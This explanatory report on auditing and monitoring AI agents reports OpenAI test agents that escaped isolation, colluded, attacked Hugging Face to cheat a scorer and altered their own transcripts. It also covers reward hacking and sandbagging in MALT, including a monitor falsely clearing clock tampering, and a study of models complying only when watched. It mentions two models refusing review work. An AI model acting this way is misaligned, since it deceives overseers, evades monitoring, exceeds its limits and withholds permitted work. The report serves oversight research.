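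In 12% of cases, the auditor first objected and then approved without new evidence. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and not to accept confidence or polish in place of evidence reduced this to 4%. The remaining failures all concerned the disclosure of model weaknesses, and they were especially common when the agent could read the auditor's full reasoning and answer its exact objection.

Krishnan attributes the false approvals to the replies because there were none in 25 cases without a reply. That control group is small. If the true rate without replies were 11%, a group of 25 would still contain no false approvals about 5% of the time:

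0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05

So the control result is compatible with a rate almost as high as the 12% seen after replies. The post does not give the number of cases behind its percentages. If 12% meant 6 of 50 and replies made no difference, all six failures would occur in the group with replies about 8% of the time by chance. The effect is plausible, given the results from Kim and Khashabi, but this experiment alone does not establish it. A larger control group in which the agent sent an irrelevant reply would also show whether the agent's argument causes the effect or a second request for a verdict is enough.

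Because every case lacked sufficient evidence, every approval counted as an error. An auditor that ignored all replies would have scored perfectly, so the experiment can't measure how many useful corrections a stricter auditor would miss.

### A rule for changing a verdict

Krishnan proposes that once an auditor has objected that the evidence does not support a requirement, it may approve only if the agent supplies admissible evidence that meets the requirement, or if the auditor explicitly withdraws the requirement and explains why. In the certification case, the auditor would need a record of disclosure or an approved remedy, not just a promise of follow-up tests, or would have to state that the weakness no longer mattered.

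Krishnan also objects that this rule is very strict and would require someone to foresee almost everything that might happen, which removes much of the benefit of using a language model as the auditor. People often change their minds for good reasons without new facts, and a new analysis of the same facts might count as new evidence.

The option to withdraw a requirement partly answers this objection, because the auditor can still accept a good argument. An agent could also talk the auditor into withdrawing a requirement, but withdrawals are easy to count and to send to a person, whereas a caveat is easy to miss in a long report. The developer could also have a new auditor compare the objection and the reply side by side.

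The rule still depends on where the evidence comes from. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent usually writes its own log, and that a log that omits a violation can look the same as one where no violation occurred. An auditor therefore cannot establish that the agent complied from this log alone, or from approvals that the agent records for itself. The evidence has to include records that neither the agent nor the team running it writes, such as a payment system's list of transactions.

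### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Krishnan compares the problem to a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied all 473 plants subject to these audits in two regions. About half kept hiring and paying their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, and in the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

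Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported 7% of particulate matter readings as above the limit, while the engineers found 59%. Most of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so the change did not come just from hiring more honest auditors. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

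The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. This makes it hard to know what would work for AI auditors, because only some of the changes apply to them. A model earns no fee, and a bonus for accuracy would affect its behaviour only if a developer used the bonus as a reward in training. However, the company that runs the agent may choose the auditing model, write its instructions and decide which records it sees. The company could try several auditors and keep the most lenient, much as a plant in Gujarat could choose an auditor likely to report favourably. An outside body could prevent this by making those choices itself.

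Repeating some of the checks carries over most directly to AI agents. In Gujarat, the engineers took new samples from the same chimneys and waste pipes instead of rereading the auditors' reports. Similarly, an overseer can rerun a program's tests or compare a payment the agent claims to have made with the bank's records. Asking a second model to read the same file would be a weaker check, because it may share the first model's errors and would see the same explanation from the agent.

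## AI reviewers of agent records

Some records are too long for people to read, so a second model has to read them even though it may share the agent's errors. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could cheat it. OpenAI later slowed its work on frontier models while strengthening its safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

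METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens (words or parts of words). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they left most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although the team also analysed more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

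### Mistakes by the reviewing agents

The reviewing agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues expect that other errors remain. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but no group of people could have read so much in six days.

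GPT-5.6 Sol also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, under a harmless-sounding description. The reviewing agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The team had another reviewing agent check the case, and it suggested that the summary might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. The attacking agent's record was apparently enough to persuade the reviewers, even though the agent was not there to argue its case.

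About 5% of the agents in the attack were also GPT-5.6 Sol, so a preference for its own work could have affected some of the reviews. The investigators were more worried that the model might deliberately deceive them, since it had knowingly joined other agents in forbidden activity. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

### How METR checked the results

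The team first tested whether it had all the relevant transcripts. It picked 100 messages at random and had a reviewing agent search for the action that produced each one. The agent found the exact action for 93 messages and the likely author of another six. With one failure in 100, up to about 5% of the activity could still have come from agents outside the dataset. An earlier version of the test had shown that OpenAI's initial selection of about 285 transcripts contained only around 30% of the activity, and OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set.

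The transcripts did not show when each action happened, so the team estimated the times from moments when an agent had looked up the time. To test the method, the team hid about 139,000 known times and estimated them from neighbouring times. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, though one was wrong by about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied 20 exact times for comparison.

The team studied behaviour by running twelve *sweeps*. In each sweep, GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript and listed examples of one kind of conduct, such as deceiving people. The investigators then read some of the examples themselves, but ran out of time to read much of the analysis from several sweeps.

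The sweeps missed some important events. An early sweep for deception did not detect that some agents had altered small parts of their own transcripts. After the team found examples in follow-up work, it ran a sweep specifically for tampering and identified at least 96 altered transcripts, about 7% of the total. Even that sweep missed known cases, so the true figure is probably higher. All the alterations the team found were small tests. The agents were trying to mislead a scorer they believed would read their transcripts, but OpenAI had not set up any such check.

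In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) argues that developers should treat an agent's records as untrusted and protect the systems that store and display them. Rein also notes that agents are still fairly bad at hiding misbehavior from people, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence.

METR's checks are most convincing on completeness and timing, where the team could compare its results with independent facts. It had no such facts about the agents' motives. Even simple counts depended on the definition used. The share of agents interested in tampering with their transcripts was at least 20% in a strict sweep and about 50% under looser criteria.

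### A labelled set of transcripts

Measuring how often an AI reviewer is right requires records whose correct labels are already known. METR (2025) released one such set, MALT, in October of that year. It contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. Its two main kinds of misbehaviour are reward hacking and *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

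The 103 examples of reward hacking occurred naturally. METR found them by looking for unusual scores, searching for telltale words and using models to sort transcripts, and people then reviewed each one. METR found no clear natural cases of deliberate sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks or hold back in other ways. Another Claude model then edited the reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction, so that "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". Most of the misbehaviour in the set comes from these 1,505 prompted transcripts. People also confirmed that 1,014 other transcripts were harmless.

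Each monitor read a transcript in pieces and gave a score from 0 to 10. METR compared the monitors at a false positive rate of 5%, about as many false alarms as its staff could check during an evaluation. The best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. In one of the surprising misses, a monitor gave the lowest possible score to an agent that had tampered with the clock used to time its program, and its output included the false statement that the agent had not interfered with any timers.

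In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false positive rate, the best monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking but still only about 80% of the sandbagging. Hall and Thompson kept METR's instructions almost unchanged, so monitors might catch more sandbagging with better instructions. Some sandbagging may also be impossible to recognise from one transcript, because it looks like honest work by a weaker model. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts.

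Monitors may do worse in real use than on MALT. METR found the natural examples partly with keywords and other models, so the dataset probably contains few hacks that such methods miss. The prompted sandbagging was often obvious, and a model that chose to sandbag might be subtler. METR also warns that the share of bad transcripts in MALT does not show how common misbehaviour is, because its staff searched for bad examples.

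### False alarms and prevalence

Suppose a company has 100,000 records, 1% of them bad, and a monitor with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. The monitor catches 800 of the 1,000 bad records and raises 4,950 false alarms on the other 99,000, so about one flag in seven is correct. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, checking all 5,750 will take about 960 hours and will not find the 200 bad records the monitor missed.

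Hall and Thompson conclude that such monitors are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The estimate works because the company can subtract the false alarms it expects. With t and f again as the true and false positive rates,

share of bad records = (flag rate − f) ÷ (t − f)

In this example the flag rate is 5.75%, so the formula gives (5.75 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 1%, which is correct.

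When misbehaviour is rare, however, the estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate. A test on 1,014 harmless records, the number in MALT, can measure a rate of 5% only to within about 1.3 percentage points either way, so a flag rate of 5.75% could mean that anywhere from none to almost 3% of records are bad. If 20% of records were bad, the same uncertainty would move the estimate only to between about 19% and 21%. A company can avoid the problem by having people check the flags, or a random sample of them. If they confirm 800 bad records and the monitor catches 80% of bad records, the total must be about 1,000.

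Both methods fail if the true positive rate changes without the company knowing, for example if the agents adapt until the monitor catches only 40% of bad records while the company still assumes 80%.

| | Before the agents adapt | After they adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Bad records | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bad records flagged | 800 | 400 |
| False alarms | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| Silent failures | 200 | 600 |
| Flag rate | 5.75% | 5.35% |
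| Estimated share of bad records | 1.0% | about 0.5% |

The agents behave as badly as before and silent failures have tripled, yet misbehaviour appears to have halved. Checking the flags by hand does not help, because dividing the 400 confirmed cases by 80% gives 500, which is still a rate of 0.5%.

The company could look for missed cases by sampling the unflagged records, but missed cases are rare. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about two bad records before the agents adapt and about six afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. Planting known bad records takes less work. Of 200 planted records, the monitor would catch about 160 before the agents adapt and about 80 afterwards. This works only if the planted records include the agents' new methods, so the company has to keep collecting recent examples.

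### Monitors inside AI companies

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, describes how companies monitor the agents they use for their own work. Monitors read the agents' transcripts and raise flags, which people review before deciding what to do. This monitoring is "offline" because it happens after the agent has acted, unlike the Codex reviewer's checks.

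AI review can be fast. In one OpenAI incident that Rein cites, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, although the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. A success like this shows that the system can work, but it gives no information about the cases the monitor misses.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes automated offline monitoring of the company's internal use of AI, and monitoring during training and evaluations. Anthropic also restricts agents with sandboxes, reviews their code changes and uses classifiers that block some actions. The company concludes that these and other measures would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its developer did not intend. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.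 The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the risk assessment.

In an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They did not think the report's evidence could confidently rule out misalignment, and they doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. If the models' limited abilities are the main protection, that protection will weaken as the models improve.

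Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight." They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and had no access to the monitoring system. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but did neither.

### Claims for outsiders to test

Outside reviewers need something definite to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra worries that auditing plans are ahead of the science.

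Apollo Research has tried to supply such claims. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose six, including these:

- Coverage: monitors operate everywhere the company uses agents internally.
- Capability: the monitors would detect a *rogue internal deployment*, in which agents run inside the company outside its control.
- Trust: the company has good reason to trust the monitors, which developers often build from their own internal models.

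A monitor needs both coverage and capability. One that catches 80% of the bad records it receives, but receives only 90% of all records, catches 72% of bad records overall, and fewer if agents misbehave more often where it has no coverage. An evaluator could test coverage much as METR did, by picking actions at random from an independent source and checking whether the monitor received them. Trust is harder to test, as METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

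A companion list, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), covers a model's attempts to subvert its developer's safeguards. Developers should be able to show that training did not reward such attempts, that strong tests found no tendency to make them, that none occurred in internal use, and that monitors would detect reasoning about them. An imperfect monitor makes it hard to show that no attempts occurred, especially if they all use methods the monitor cannot recognise.

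Testing these claims requires much more access than METR had for its review of Anthropic. *Embedded evaluators* work inside a company with access similar to its employees'. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that they work continuously, cover the monitoring of internal agents, and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

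Two pilots provide some experience to build on. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of their internal agents early in 2026, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In November, Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI has agreed to let them publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work.

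### Behaviour that depends on being watched

Estimates from monitored records can mislead, even with an accurate monitor, if agents behave differently when they think nobody is watching. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary-looking training can strengthen this tendency in a model that already has certain traits.

Researchers trained Kimi K2.6, an openly available model, on written documents and example tasks to give it four traits: aiming to help as many people as possible over time, treating rules as means to an end, acting on realistic probabilities rather than worst cases, and understanding how oversight works. None of the training material showed the model behaving differently when watched.

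The researchers then used reinforcement learning in three settings where a company rule conflicted with the user's interests. In one, the model was a sales agent that had to recommend a paid plan to customers who needed only the free one. A file showed whether anyone was monitoring the session. The researchers monitored every training session and rewarded the model for following the rule, so a model that always obeyed would earn the same reward as one that obeyed only when monitored.

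They measured the difference with what they call the *oversight flip*:

oversight flip = compliance when monitored − compliance when unmonitored

It ranged from 1 to 18 percentage points across the three settings before reinforcement learning, and from 43 to 95 points afterwards. When the trained model complied under monitoring, its written reasoning usually revealed why. At least 92% of these cases included reasoning about the consequences of oversight, compared with between 2% and 26% before training.

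Mitrani Hadida and colleagues attribute the effect to their whole training process rather than to reinforcement learning alone. A comparison model without the implanted traits showed no such behaviour in two settings after the same reinforcement learning, and only some in the third, where it mostly reasoned about following company policy. They chose the wording of the tasks partly to make reasoning about oversight common at the start. The result appeared fully in one other model and partly in another, but not in the Nemotron models they tried. The model's motive was fairly benign, since it broke the rules to help customers.

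If a deployed agent behaved this way, a developer could badly underestimate how often it broke the rules. Suppose the agent follows a rule in 95% of the sessions it believes are monitored and in 20% of the others. If the developer monitors 10% of sessions and the agent can tell which ones, the monitored records show violations in 5% of sessions, while the rate across all sessions is 72.5%. A better monitor would not change the developer's estimate, because the records it reads contain few violations.

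The developer could remove the signs that distinguish monitored sessions from unmonitored ones. It could also include training sessions that look unmonitored but still affect the reward. An agent that obeys only when it seems to be watched would then receive less reward than one that always obeys. Both measures depend on the agent being unable to tell which sessions affect the reward.
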